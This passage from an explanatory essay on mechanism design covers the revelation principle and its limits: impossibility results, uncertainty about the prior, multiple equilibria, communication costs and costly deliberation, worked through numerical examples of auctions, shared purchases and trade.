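Now suppose the values are $200 and $150. The room is worth $350 to them together and costs $300, but their bids of $158.33 and $125 total only $283.33, so the room stays as it is. Under the direct version, both would have written their true values, and the procedure would still have rejected a job that both could see was worth doing.

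If built-in advocates play the bidding game for Jack and Jill, the result is the $375 rule, and this direct version agrees with the bidding game to the cent. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer either one, which counts against reading the principle as a recipe. A designer who chooses the direct version needs another reason, such as sparing Jack the calculus. A designer might prefer the bidding game because it is easy to explain and its rules do not mention the prior, whereas the $375 rule suits values spread evenly between $0 and $300 and would need changing if the prior changed.

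### Whom the impossibility binds

A disappointed reader of badger's post thought the $375 rule was no better than ordinary negotiation. That is probably right as advice for living with a housemate. But negotiation is also a mechanism, because it has moves and outcomes. If Jack and Jill haggle, each free to walk away, and reach an equilibrium, they cannot gain more than $42.19 on average either.

Nobody had to build an advocate to reach that conclusion, because the advocates are only part of the argument. If some style of haggling did better, imaginary advocates could copy it, and a truthful mechanism would exist that the arithmetic has ruled out. It therefore doesn't matter whether real advocates would be expensive, indiscreet or likely to make mistakes. But for the $375 rule to be used in practice, Jack and Jill would have to trust whoever ran it, believe that honesty was in their interest,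 and accept the prior behind it.

The limit also depends on the setting. According to work by Satterthwaite and colleagues that badger cites, a market with at least six people on each side loses less than 1% of the possible gains to private information. For something everyone shares, such as a painted room, the loss tends to grow with the size of the group. If two people each start out owning half of an object, there is an efficient mechanism for deciding who should have all of it.

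The principle also applies only to players who reach equilibrium. Suppose Jack and Jill value the painted room at $200 and $150 and honestly bid those amounts. The bids total $350, so they paint, and he pays $175 and she pays $125. If they always bid honestly, they paint every time they should, cover the whole bill themselves, and never lose by it. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem rules this out only for people who would bid less than their values if they gained by it. Jack would gain by it. Against an honest Jill, his best bid is about $133, which raises his average gain from $33.33 to $44.44 but leaves the room unpainted when her value is $150.

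The $375 rule cannot benefit from such honesty. It turns down $200 and $150 even if both people are honest, because the rule already includes the shading. badger concedes that the bidding game could be the better choice if people are sometimes honest. Other designs exploit players' mistakes more deliberately. badger suggests that one could add to each person's type whether they are helpful or strategic, and then apply the revelation principle again. That would give the best achievable result for a population with both kinds of people, but it would not give a usable procedure, because anyone could see that admitting to being helpful meant getting less.

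Departures from equilibrium can just as easily make things worse. If Jack and Jill are both too cautious and bid half their values, their bids never total more than $300, and in practice they never paint. So the sceptic's doubts about equilibrium also apply to the impossibility results. The claim that no mechanism can do better than $42.19 holds for skilled, self-interested players with correct beliefs about each other, and is at most a guide for anyone else.

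Even skilled players may settle on different equilibria, and the bidding game has several. Jack and Jill might both bid $150 when the room is worth at least that to them and nothing otherwise. Neither gains by bidding differently, and the outcome is the same as in the vote. Or both might always bid nothing. Jack could then get the room painted only by bidding the full $300. It is never worth more than that to him, so he has no reason to bid, and the same is true of Jill. As badger explains, each equilibrium gives its own truthful mechanism, and the principle cannot settle whether some set of rules would have only good equilibria. The Nobel Prize account treats this as the one problem the principle left open. A theorist who wants to know what is possible can pick the best equilibrium, but someone building an advocate for Jack needs to know which one Jill is playing. The sceptic's tourist,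 who bids at an Italian auction by American habits, reasons correctly but is wrong about which equilibrium the other bidders are playing.

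## What must the advocate know about the other players?

When Ruth has a dominant strategy, her advocate needs to know only the rules and her type, and can ignore Tomas. In the second-price auction, she has no reason to lie even if the designer and the advocate are both completely wrong about what the painting is worth to him.

### How rarely the easy case arises

Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that a designer can seldom count on this. Their theorem covers rules that pick one winner from the voters' rankings of the candidates without using chance. If voters may hold any ranking, at least three candidates can win, and no voter can ever gain by submitting a false ranking, then the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that the same voter's favourite among the candidates who can win always wins.

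In an ordinary vote, a voter's advocate would need to predict the other ballots. Four people prefer Ana, three prefer Ben and two prefer Cleo, and Cleo's supporters like Ben better than Ana. If everyone votes honestly, Ana wins with four votes. If Cleo's supporters vote for Ben instead, he beats Ana by five to four. But if two of Ana's supporters were about to switch to Cleo, Cleo's own supporters should vote for her, because she would then win with four votes.

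The proof is short for two voters. Jack and Jill must choose white, blue or green for their room, and they want a rule under which neither can gain by lying. If each colour can win, such a rule never picks a colour when both of them prefer the same alternative. Suppose Jack ranks white first, then blue, then green, while Jill ranks blue first, then white, then green. The rule can't pick green, because both prefer blue. Suppose it picks white, and Jill then moves white to the bottom of her list. Green still can't win, and neither can blue, because Jill could then have got blue under her original preferences by submitting this new ranking. So white wins even though Jill now likes it least. If any other ranking of hers would stop white from winning, she would submit that one instead, so white must win whatever she submits. Jack can therefore always get white when it is his favourite. If the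 rule had picked blue at the start, the same steps would show that Jill can always get blue when it is her favourite.

Repeating the argument with other pairs of colours shows that either Jack or Jill has the same power over each colour. It must be Jack every time, because if Jill had it over green, say, the rule would have to pick two colours whenever he wanted white and she wanted green.

The revelation principle connects the theorem about rankings to Gibbard's result about game forms. If an elaborate procedure gave every voter a dominant strategy, built-in advocates could turn it into a rule in which honest ranking is dominant, and the theorem would apply to that rule.

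A designer can avoid this problem, but must give something up to do so. With only two candidates, majority rule makes honest voting a dominant strategy. The designer can also draw one ballot at random and elect its first choice. Nobody gains by lying, but Gibbard thought this "leaves too much to chance". Another option is to limit the rule to cases where people's preferences have a known shape. If three housemates each have an ideal temperature and like the thermostat setting less the further it is from that ideal, they can set it to the middle of the three ideals. Someone who wants 18 degrees when the middle is 20 can move the result only by claiming to want more than 20, which makes it worse for them.

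### What a wrong prior does to honesty

Outside these cases the advocate has to rely on a prior, which can be wrong. The built-in advocates in the first-price auction bid half of each reported value because the designer believed that both values could be anywhere from $0 to $100. Suppose this is right about Ruth, but Tomas's value is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $50, and Ruth knows it. If Tomas is honest, his advocate never bids more than $25, so Ruth is in the same position as when he bid a quarter of his value. She gains $55 by reporting $50 and only $40 by reporting her true value of $80, so she lies.

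A better-informed designer could not fix this by adjusting one number. Griesmer, Levitan and Shubik solved the first-price auction in 1967 for two bidders with one range of values twice as wide as the other. Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, uses their solution to show how complicated equilibrium bidding becomes even with such simple priors. With ranges of $50 and $100, the bid *b* of a bidder whose value is *v* satisfies

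1/*v* = 1/(2*b*) − 0.00015*b* for Ruth, and 1/*v* = 1/(2*b*) + 0.00015*b* for Tomas.

If the painting is worth $80 to Ruth, she should bid about $29.53. If it is worth $40 to Tomas, he should bid about $23.24, which is more than half his value. Tomas wins whenever his value is above about $46.82, even though the painting is worth $80 to Ruth. Correct advocates would have to use a different bidding curve for each bidder.

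Some errors in the prior do no harm. If Tomas's value could be anywhere up to $200, Ruth's average gain from reporting *r* would be (*r*/200)(80 − *r*/2), which is still largest at 80. But even a correct prior may not keep Ruth honest if she doesn't believe it. If the range really runs to $100 but Ruth thinks it stops at $50, she will report 50 and gain $27.50 on average, instead of the $32 she would gain by reporting 80.

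### Wilson's objection

The standard theory assumes that the prior is **common knowledge**, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The economist Robert Wilson objected to this in the 1980s. He thought traders might really have common knowledge of an auction's rules, but hardly of the probabilities that each assigns to the others' preferences, and that theorists should rely on such assumptions less and less. *Game-theoretic analyses of trading processes* (2013), a chapter by Wilson first published in 1987, describes a research programme in that spirit, to find out whether familiar rules, such as auctions in which buyers and sellers both name prices, do as well as incentives allow across a wide range of environments. Economists now call the objection the Wilson doctrine and are still working on it. For example, *Robust Mechanism Design on Networks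 with Externalities* (2026) works out when an efficient mechanism that does not depend on beliefs exists for people linked in a network.

Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust mechanism design*, made the objection precise by separating what a player wants from what the player believes about the others, including the others' own beliefs. A designer who distrusts the prior wants honesty to be an equilibrium whatever the players believe.

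This list of conditions, one for each belief a player might have, often reduces to a single condition that economists call **ex post** implementation. Honesty must be best for each player whatever types the others have, provided the others are honest. Nobody then regrets having been honest after learning the others' types. To see why, suppose the designer wants one particular outcome for each combination of types. Ruth might be certain that Tomas's value is $60. A mechanism that keeps her honest under every belief must keep her honest under this one, so honesty must be best for her when his value is $60. The same is true for every other value he might have.

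Ruth cares only about her own value for the painting, and any report that Tomas makes is the honest report of some type. So if honesty is her best response to every type he might have when he reports honestly, it is her best response to every report he could make, which makes it a dominant strategy. When an advocate bids for someone like Ruth, either honesty is dominant or whether it is best depends on what she believes about Tomas.

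Bergemann and Morris show that the reduction works if the designer has a single outcome in mind for each combination of types, or if everyone values money in the same simple way and the designer can move it around without restriction. It doesn't hold in general, and it fails even in some settings with money if the payments have to balance. A designer who would accept any of several outcomes can use a mechanism that produces different acceptable outcomes under different beliefs, and a rule based only on what people want can't copy it. Ordinary haggling works like this, because the price Erika asks for her piano depends on what she thinks Peter would pay.

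### The revelation gap

Suppose the players know the prior but the designer does not. The designer wants one set of rules that works well whatever the prior is. Hartline's example is eBay, which uses the same rules for every item, lets each seller set a price or hold an auction, and takes a percentage of the sale.

The revelation principle fails here because built-in advocates copy the players' equilibrium strategies, which depend on the prior, and the designer does not know the prior (Feng and Hartline, 2018). In *An End-to-end Argument in Mechanism Design (Prior-independent Auctions for Budgeted Agents)*, Feng and Hartline compare each mechanism's performance with that of the best mechanism a designer who knew the prior could have used. The worst ratio over all priors in some class is the mechanism's guarantee. The **revelation gap** is the share of the best achievable guarantee that a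 designer loses by using only truthful mechanisms.

Trade between one buyer and one seller gives the largest possible gap. In the random-proposer mechanism, a coin toss decides whether Erika or Peter makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Whoever proposes does at least as well as they would in any other mechanism that needs no outside money. Since each proposes half the time, together they get at least half of what the best mechanism would give them, under every prior. If both values are spread evenly from $0 to $1,000, Peter offers half his value and Erika asks for the midpoint between her value and $1,000. Their average joint gain is then $125, compared with $140.63 under the best mechanism.

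No truthful mechanism can guarantee any fraction of the gains from trade. Let *q* be the lowest probability of a sale among all the pairs of values at which a sale would be worthwhile, and suppose it occurs when Erika's value is $500 and Peter's is $700. Peter could claim a value just above $500. A buyer who really had that value would not pay more than about $500 per sale, so the lie would gain Peter at least $200 × *q*, and the mechanism must give him at least that much for telling the truth. Erika could claim a value just below $700, so she must also get at least $200 × *q*. Together they need at least $400 × *q*, but a sale with probability *q* creates only $200 × *q*, so without outside money *q* must be zero.

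When the buyer's payment must go to the seller, the only truthful mechanisms, in practice, are those that fix a price in advance or draw one at random, and let both sides accept or refuse it. A price of $500 gives Erika and Peter a combined $125 on average, the same as the random proposer. If pianos like hers were worth at most $100, the $500 price would never produce a sale, but the random proposer would still give them $12.50 on average with no change to its rules.

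The other gaps are smaller. Feng and Hartline consider an auction in which all bidders have the same publicly known budget, and the aim is to give the item to someone who values it highly. They assume lower values are at least as common as higher ones. The best mechanism treats everyone above a certain value alike and ranks the rest, and the cutoff depends on the prior. In an all-pay auction, where every bidder pays their bid and the highest wins, bidders find that cutoff themselves, so the designer gets the best possible result without knowing the prior. With two bidders, budgets of $1 million and values spread evenly from zero to $5.5 million, anyone whose value is $2 million or more bids the whole budget.

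For these two bidders, every mechanism that stays truthful under all priors loses at least 1% of the achievable value. That is a small loss, but Feng and Hartline point out that even crude mechanisms lose a limited share. With two bidders who have uniformly distributed values and no budget limits, giving the item away at random loses only a quarter.

*Revelation Gap for Pricing from Samples* (Feng, Hartline and Li, 2021) shows a gap in revenue between truthful and indirect mechanisms. A seller has one buyer and knows only one sample from the distribution of the buyer's value, such as the amount an earlier customer was willing to pay. A truthful mechanism can only use the sample to set a price. The paper's indirect mechanism asks the buyer for a bid and hands over the item if the bid is higher than the sample. Whether or not the buyer gets the item, the mechanism charges a fixed fraction of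 the bid or the sample, whichever is lower. For one class of priors, Hartline describes an equivalent form in which the buyer must agree to pay 82.4% of the sample before seeing the sample.

Suppose values are spread evenly from $0 to $100. The buyer expects a price of $41.20 and agrees to buy if the item is worth at least that much to them. The seller earns $24.23 on average, against $25 for a seller who knows the prior and charges $50. If the buyer saw the sample before deciding, the same percentage would bring in only $18.57, because a high sample would lose the sale and a low one would sell the item for too little.

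| Setting | Worst case, best truthful mechanism | Worst case, indirect mechanism | Revelation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer, one seller | 0% | at least 50% | 100% |
| Bidders with equal budgets | 37% to 99% | 100% | 1% to 63% |
| Pricing from one sample, thin-tailed priors | 64% to 65% | at least 77% | 16% to 31% |
| Pricing from one sample, wider class of priors | 50% to 51% | at least 54% | 6% to 46% |

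The worst case over every possible prior is a harsh test, because a seller of one painting knows roughly what paintings cost. The gap matters more to a platform that handles postage stamps and cars under the same rules. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that the indirect mechanisms work only if the buyer knows the prior, whereas a truthful mechanism of this sort requires nobody to know it. With an indirect mechanism, someone on the buyer's side has to work out that the average sample is $50.

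This is a reason for the players, rather than the seller, to employ the advocates. A seller who lacks the prior can't supply good built-in advocates, but each player might have a private one that knows the market. Feng and Hartline compare this arrangement with the design of the internet, whose engineers kept the shared protocols simple and left the complicated work to the applications at either end.

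### Asking the players for the prior

The designer could also ask the players, since they know the prior. Morris and Bergemann (2004), in *Robust Mechanism Design*, an earlier version of their paper, show that a designer who can use money freely can extract everything the players believe. For example, the designer could offer Ruth a menu of bets about Tomas's report, and her choice would reveal how likely she thinks each report is.

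Economists have also designed mechanisms that ask each player for the prior and check the answers against each other. With several players, these mechanisms come as close as the designer likes to the best mechanism for the true prior, which would remove the revelation gap. Hartline takes this result as evidence against the model. Feng and Hartline call such mechanisms "both fragile and impractical" because the mechanisms rely too literally on the assumption of equilibrium.

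The objection seems fair, because a player must know the prior exactly and expect the others to report it honestly. If Ruth expected Tomas to name a false prior, and the designer punished them for disagreeing, she would do best to name the same one. Matching lies can therefore be an equilibrium, just as honest answers are.

### Which equilibrium are the others playing?

In the LessWrong sceptic's example, auctioneers all over the world use the same mechanism. It has two equilibria, and the goods go to the right people in both. Italians always play one and Americans always play the other. When an American tourist in Italy bids as people do at home, the goods go to the wrong people, and the Italians may also wish they had bid differently.

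Such a mismatch lowers the joint gain in Jack and Jill's bidding game. If Jack bids two thirds of his value plus $25 while Jill plays the equilibrium in which people bid either $150 or nothing, they paint only when his value is at least $187.50 and hers is at least $150. Their average joint gain is then $31.64, less than in either equilibrium.

Private advocates can play strategies from different equilibria, even if they know the prior and the rules perfectly. Built-in advocates avoid this mismatch because the designer picks one equilibrium for everybody.

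Even when advocates are built into the game, the players still have to decide what to report to them. Peter Hammond, one of the three economists behind the 1979 proof, warns in *A Revelation Principle for (Boundedly) Bayesian Rationalizable Strategies* (Hammond, 1993) that honesty is often only one of several equilibria in the direct mechanism, and not always the most plausible. He cites a 1984 study by Joel Demski and David Sappington of an employer with two agents who know something about each other. Under some truthful mechanisms, the agents can jointly switch to an "untruthful" equilibrium that both prefer.

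Suppose two sales agents both know whether this year's market is good or bad, and their employer asks each of them which it is. If they agree, the employer sets a hard target for a good market and an easy one for a bad market. If they disagree, neither gets a bonus. Honesty is an equilibrium, because an agent who lies alone loses the bonus. But always saying "bad" is also an equilibrium, for the same reason, and in a good year it gives both agents an easy target. The revelation principle guarantees only that the honest equilibrium exists.

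Maskin prefers a stricter standard, called **full implementation**, under which every equilibrium must give an acceptable outcome. Direct mechanisms can be worse at meeting this standard than indirect ones. In 1989, Thomas Palfrey and Sanjay Srivastava gave an example in which an indirect mechanism has only good equilibria, while every direct mechanism that gives the same outcome when players are honest also has bad ones.

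Dominant strategies help here too, because Ruth can bid her value without guessing which equilibrium Tomas has in mind. Other equilibria still exist. In the second-price auction, Tomas could always bid $100 and Ruth could always bid nothing. Neither would gain by changing, since Ruth could win only by paying $100. But her zero bid is never better than an honest one and is worse whenever Tomas bids less than $80, so no competent advocate would make it.

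### A principle for optimists

Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, proves that multiple equilibria limit the principle itself. Truthful direct mechanisms are always good enough only if the designer assumes that, when a mechanism has several equilibria, the players will choose the one she likes best.

The central example has two players who each privately see a coin land heads or tails. The designer asks each what they saw and records the two answers. She gets 10 if both records are right, 4 if both are wrong and 1 if only one is right. Each player gets 0 if both records are right or both are wrong, and −1 otherwise, so each wants to lie exactly when the other does.

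It is an equilibrium for both players to be honest, and another for both to lie. There are also equilibria in which each record is right half the time, which give the designer 10/4 + 4/4 + 1/2 = 4 on average. Her possible equilibrium payoffs are therefore 10 and 4.

Now let each player write "C" instead of a report. Whitmeyer chooses the payoffs for C so that each player faces this table:

| | Other is honest | Other lies | Other writes C |
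|---|---|---|---|
| Be honest | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Lie | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Write C | −½ | 1 | −½ |

Writing C is better than lying in every column, so nobody lies. With lying ruled out, honesty is better than C in both remaining columns, so both players are honest and the designer gets 10 for certain. The option to write C removes the bad equilibria even though nobody uses it.

No direct mechanism can do the same. To earn 10, the designer's records must match both coins however they fall, so a player who sees heads must answer differently from one who sees tails. A direct mechanism allows only two answers, heads and tails, so there is no third answer to serve as C. The only direct mechanism that can earn 10 is the original one, perhaps with the words swapped, and it can also earn 4.

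This doesn't matter to a designer who expects the best equilibrium. But a designer who fears the worst one, or averages over the equilibria, values the mechanism with C at 10 and the direct one at less. The bad equilibrium is strict, meaning each player strictly prefers lying if the other lies, so small changes to the direct mechanism don't remove it.

Whitmeyer extends this to any rule that gives a set of equilibrium payoffs a score between the worst and the best, as long as the score does not jump when the payoffs change slightly. If the score ever falls short of the best payoff, it does so for some finite list of payoffs, and Whitmeyer builds an environment whose equilibrium payoffs are exactly that list. The types are arranged in a circle, and in each equilibrium both players misreport by the same number of steps. Adding a message again leaves only the honest equilibrium, and no direct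 mechanism can do as well. So the principle holds in every environment only if the designer always assumes her favourite equilibrium will be played, in which case the ordinary proof applies.

This holds even when types are independent and each player's payoff depends only on their own type. But the result concerns all environments taken together, so it need not hold in each one. For example, in an auction where honesty is a dominant strategy, a cautious designer may lose nothing by using a truthful mechanism.

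### When the designer does not know the prior

Whitmeyer then supposes that the players know the prior but the designer knows only a set of possible priors. For the principle to hold in every case, each type must have the same beliefs about the other players under every prior in the set. If at least two players have private information, this requires the set to contain only one prior, which means the designer knows it too. When beliefs differ across priors, Whitmeyer can construct a case in which some type prefers honesty under one prior and lying under another, and the principle fails however optimistic the designer is.

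When only one player has private information, the designer can be unsure of the prior, but she has to be optimistic about that too. In a version of Whitmeyer's example, a firm must book a beginners' or an advanced course for a new recruit. The recruit knows which one would fit but prefers the beginners' course either way. A manager wants the course to fit and knows whether 80% or 20% of this year's recruits are beginners. If the firm lets the manager choose, the course fits 80% of the time in either case.

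A direct mechanism asks players for their types, but the recruit's report is useless because every recruit wants the same course, and the manager has no type to report. The firm can always book the beginners' course, which fits 80% of the time in one kind of year and 20% in the other, or choose at random. Only a firm that assumes the year will suit its choice would consider either option as good as asking the manager. If the players may report the prior as part of their types, the manager can say what kind of year it is. The designer then no longer needs to be optimistic about the prior, only about the equilibrium.

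### Buying a single equilibrium

Whitmeyer also offers a fix for designers who know the prior and can set payments freely. It requires that players' types be independent, that players care only about their own type and the outcome, and that money add to or subtract from their payoffs. Under these conditions, for any equilibrium of any mechanism that players are willing to join, some direct mechanism gives the designer almost exactly the same payoff, and honest reporting is its only equilibrium.

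The method adds side bets on the reports. Suppose Ruth and Tomas each have a high or a low value with equal probability. Ruth receives a large sum if their reports match and pays the same sum if they differ, and Tomas takes the other side of the bet. If Tomas is honest, he reports "high" half the time, so Ruth's bet is worth nothing on average, whatever she reports. The bets therefore don't change either player's incentives when the other is honest.

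But suppose Tomas says "low" too often. Ruth then gains by always saying "low", which gives Tomas a reason to say "high". If the stakes are big enough, the players can settle only on saying "high" and "low" about as often as they would if everyone were honest. Ruth cares only about how often Tomas makes each report, not whether it is true, so honesty is now her best choice, and the same holds for him. Whitmeyer raises the stakes faster for some players than for others, which rules out the remaining small departures from honesty.

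This result does not cover the sales agents, because they see the same market and so their types are not independent. The bets also depend on an accurate prior. If the stake is $1,000 and Tomas's value is actually high 60% of the time, Ruth gains $200 on average from the bet by saying "high", whatever the painting is worth to her. The painting is worth at most $100 to her, so a modest error in the prior would matter more to her than the auction.

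## Can players tell the advocate everything it needs to know?

For the painting, Ruth's advocate needs one number from her. Suppose instead that the seller is clearing a house with 30 objects, and that Ruth and Tomas each want some of them. Two candlesticks may be worth more as a pair than separately, and a second dining table may be worth almost nothing to someone who already has one. Ruth's type is then a value for every set of objects she might end up with. There are 2³⁰ − 1 = 1,073,741,823 such sets, and writing down one value per second without a break would take her about 34 years.

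The length of a report doesn't affect the revelation principle, because its proof allows types of any length. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, describe reporting a value for every combination of 30 objects as "beyond the capabilities of any human or machine". A computer can now send the billion numbers this takes in minutes, but someone still has to come up with them, and each extra object doubles how many there are.

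### What an efficient sale requires

Most of those values would not matter, so the seller might hope to ask only for the ones that do. Nisan and Segal studied the least communication needed to always find the best division, meaning the one with the highest total value. An example with two objects shows the difficulty.

| | Lamp | Rug | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | $30 | $40 | $100 |
| Tomas | $60 | $70 | $100 |

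Every way of dividing the lamp and the rug between them gives a total of $100. But if Ruth valued the rug at $41, the best division would be to give her the rug and Tomas the lamp. So the seller can't be sure that a division is best without learning something about Ruth's value for the rug, and the same is true of every other number in the table. With 30 objects and values arranged like this, the seller needs to learn something about every set of objects.

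Nisan and Segal prove that any procedure that always finds the best division must also reveal a price for every set of items, such that each bidder would choose their own share at those prices. In general, this takes at least as much communication as one bidder's full report. The result holds even if both bidders are honest, so it doesn't depend on incentives.

Settling for a good division instead of the best one helps surprisingly little. If the seller puts all 30 objects in one lot and sells it to whichever of the two bidders values it more, the sale achieves at least half of the best possible total value. To guarantee any larger share, the bidders must communicate an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of objects.

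This is no reason to prefer an indirect mechanism to an advocate, because no mechanism avoids it. The seller's problem is easier if a higher price for one object never makes a bidder want less of the others. One price per object is then enough, and the seller can find the 30 prices fairly quickly. The candlesticks don't meet this condition. A slightly weaker condition is that each extra object adds less value than it would have added to a smaller collection. Nisan and Segal show that this isn't enough to avoid exponential communication. If the objects are identical, finding the exact best division requires communicating as many numbers as there are objects, but getting close to it takes only a few bits.

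### One question at a time

Sometimes a report has to be long only because everyone reports at once. Suppose Tomas may keep whichever of the 30 objects he likes, and Ruth may then buy everything he leaves for $500. If they report at the same time, Ruth has to say whether she would pay $500 for each set Tomas might leave, which takes over a billion yes-or-no answers. If Tomas goes first, he answers 30 yes-or-no questions and Ruth answers one. Neither has a reason to lie in either version.

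Conitzer and Sandholm (2004), in *Computational criticisms of the revelation principle*, proved that in some settings a mechanism with several steps reduces communication and computation from exponential to linear in the size of the problem. They also criticised the insistence on truthful mechanisms, because players may be unable to work out the best lie.

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) includes the effort of reporting in the players' payoffs. In one version of its example, Jack and Jill each hold a string of 1,000 digits, each 0 or 1. The strings are either identical or agree in at most ten places. Each player earns 1 for correctly guessing which is true, but only if they have sent fewer than 12 digits. A mediator can ask both for their first eleven digits and tell them whether these match. Eleven matching digits prove that the strings are identical, because different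 strings agree in at most ten places.

Jack and Jill are happy to be honest with this mediator. But if a mediator asked for the whole string, they would earn nothing by sending it, whatever the mediator did next. Full and honest reporting therefore cannot be an equilibrium, although the game has an equilibrium with a mediator. The sharp cutoff at 12 digits is artificial, but the example shows that the principle fails once reporting is burdensome enough.

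In both examples, the players need to give up only the single, complete report. They still just answer questions about themselves, and an advocate can still handle any strategy. *Constrained Automated Mechanism Design for Infinite Games of Incomplete Information* (2012) makes this point in partial reply to the computational critics, using rising-price auctions as the example. More generally, an administrator can send each player a form that lists broad categories of types. The player ticks the one that contains their type, and each later form divides the chosen category further until the administrator knows enough to choose an outcome.

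The seller might first ask Ruth and Tomas whether the painting is worth at least $50 to each of them, and both would say yes. If the seller then asked about $75, Ruth would say yes and Tomas would say no, so two questions each are enough to show who should get it. *A Study of Limited-Precision, Incremental Elicitation* (2005) examines auctions of this kind, in which bidders report their values with increasing precision. In *Automated Design of Multistage Mechanisms*, Sandholm, Conitzer and Boutilier showed how to turn a given one-step mechanism into the most efficient sequence of questions, once the designer has specified a tree of possible questions.

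A revelation principle holds even for this kind of questioning. A strategy is "obviously" dominant if its worst possible result is at least as good as the best possible result of departing from it. *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* (2016) proves that if some mechanism implements a social choice function in obviously dominant strategies, so does one in which players reveal their preferences gradually and honesty is obviously dominant.

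Under weaker standards, the order of the questions can give players a reason to lie, because a question may reveal what the other players have said. For example, the built-in advocates bid half of each reported value. If the seller asked Tomas first and then asked Ruth whether the painting was worth more than $60 to her, she could guess his answer and report just above it. A designer who relies on a Bayes-Nash equilibrium has to hide the earlier answers, which limits how much later questions can depend on them.

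### What honesty adds to the bill

After two questions each, the seller knows that Ruth should have the painting but not what to charge her. In a second-price auction she pays Tomas's value, which is between $50 and $74. Finding that value in whole dollars takes up to five more yes-or-no questions, which the seller needs only to set a price that gives Ruth no reason to lie. With a single object, these extra questions don't raise the worst-case total, because when the two values are almost equal, the seller needs nearly all their digits just to find the winner.

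In 2009, Ronald Fadel and Ilya Segal proved that if honest players can settle on an outcome by exchanging *c* bits, then 2*ᶜ* − 1 bits are enough to make honesty an equilibrium as well. For *c* = 10 that is 1,023 bits, which is also the largest number of different questions that ten rounds of yes-or-no answers can contain, counting every branch the conversation might take. A player who answered all of them in advance would hand over a complete strategy. The worst case Fadel and Segal found needed only one extra bit, which left a large gap between their example and their upper bound.

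In 2020, Sepehr Assadi and colleagues gave the first proof that requiring truthfulness can reduce the total value an auction of many objects guarantees when communication is limited. They studied auctions with two bidders, in which each bidder's value for a set of objects is the highest total that any of several price lists gives it. If the bidders are honest, a known algorithm always achieves at least 75% of the best possible total value, using an amount of communication that grows no faster than some power of the number of objects. Truthful mechanisms with the same limit on communication cannot guarantee more than about 74.6%.

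A year later, computer scientists answered Fadel and Segal's question by constructing a two-player problem that honest players can solve with few bits of communication. Any mechanism that makes honesty an ex post equilibrium, meaning that neither player regrets being honest after learning the other's type, needs exponentially more. They also found a problem that an ex post mechanism can solve with few bits, while a dominant-strategy mechanism needs exponentially more.

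For someone like Ruth, who cares only about her own value, those two standards are the same when everyone reports at once, but they differ when players speak in turn. Suppose Ruth values the item in a second-price auction at $80 and announces her bid before Tomas bids. If Tomas is honest, he bids his value whatever she says, so honesty is best for her. But he could have a perverse plan to bid $79 if she bids $80 and nothing if she bids $95. She would then gain $1 by being honest and $80 by bidding $95, so honesty is not a dominant strategy. Simultaneous reports make such plans impossible, but the players lose whatever they saved by speaking in turn.

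Researchers have since found that dominant-strategy mechanisms need more communication in some familiar auctions too, including auctions of identical items in which each extra unit is worth less to a bidder than the one before. In these auctions, a mechanism can make honesty an ex post equilibrium with communication that grows far more slowly than the description of the bidders' preferences, and no dominant-strategy mechanism can match that. In other cases, the increase is limited. According to *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* (2016), if an ex post mechanism works for any values two bidders might have, a dominant-strategy version needs at most three times the communication plus two bits per object. For 30 objects, a 1,000-bit mechanism would need at most 3,060 bits.

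These theorems describe worst cases, and researchers designed some of the problems to be hard. A seller with 30 ordinary objects can't use the theorems to predict how many questions to expect.

### Players who don't know their own values

So far Ruth has always had a number to report, even if it took a long time to write down. Larson and Sandholm's *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation* studies players who have to work out what something is worth to them. Its main example is a haulage company bidding for an extra delivery. The value of the delivery depends on the cheapest routes with and without it, and no known method finds those quickly in every large case. The orders might arrive on Friday evening for trucks that leave on Monday morning, leaving only the weekend to plan the routes. An art buyer who has to investigate whether a painting is a forgery is in a similar position.

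Larson and Sandholm call this work **deliberation** and treat it as part of a player's strategy. A strategy then specifies what to investigate and for how long, as well as what to bid. In a **deliberation equilibrium**, nobody can gain by changing either part.

The revelation principle still holds for such players if their type includes everything that goes into their deliberation: their algorithms, how much the results improve with more effort, what that effort costs, and the problem itself. A mediator collects this information, deliberates exactly as each player would have, charges each player what that would have cost, and bids for them. Larson and Sandholm consider this impractical because the players must hand over everything they use to make decisions, and the mediator needs enough computing power to deliberate for all of them.

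An advocate could instead ask players only for their values, but then a player may want to investigate a rival. Suppose Ruth and Tomas run haulage firms and bid in a second-price auction for a delivery contract. The contract is worth either $900 or $300 to Tomas. He knows which, but Ruth considers both equally likely. Ruth is equally likely to gain $800 from the contract or lose $800 on it, and finding out which would cost her $80. She can find out what it is worth to Tomas for $10.

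| What Ruth does | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 |
| Works out her own value, then bids it | $45 |
| Finds out Tomas's value, and works out her own only if his is $300 | $75 |

If the contract is worth $900 to Tomas, Ruth can't win it at a profit, so working out her own value would waste $80. Once she knows her value, bidding it is still a dominant strategy. But she now has to consider Tomas when deciding whether to work out her value, whereas she could ignore him when she knew it from the start.

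The seller could try asking Tomas first and telling Ruth what he said, so that she doesn't have to snoop. Suppose the contract is worth $300 to Tomas. If he admits this, Ruth works out her own value. Half the time she outbids him, and otherwise he gets the contract for nothing, so he gains $150 on average. If he claims $900, Ruth stays out and he gains $300, so he lies.

Larson and Sandholm prove a general result of this kind for mechanisms in which players send messages only about values, the mechanism does not deliberate for them, and their messages affect the outcome. No such mechanism can guarantee both that players never study a rival's value and that they never send a message that would convince others their true value was impossible. The problem does not arise in every case. For example, if Ruth could work out her own value for $20 or less, she would have no reason to look into Tomas's.

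The proof relies on auctions in which a bidder pays less when the rival stays out, and a fixed price removes the temptation to snoop on the rival. Suppose the seller offers the contract to Tomas for $500 and, if he refuses, offers it to Ruth for the same price. Tomas accepts if it is worth $900 to him and refuses if it is worth $300, because buying it then would lose him $200. Ruth works out her value only if she gets the offer, and then gains $70 on average. Neither snoops or lies, but a quarter of the time neither buys the contract, even though it is worth $300 to Tomas. Elisa Celis and colleagues found that selling at fixed prices to one bidder after another gives players dominant strategies in many settings where deliberation is costly, and that the seller can earn revenue within a small factor of the best possible.

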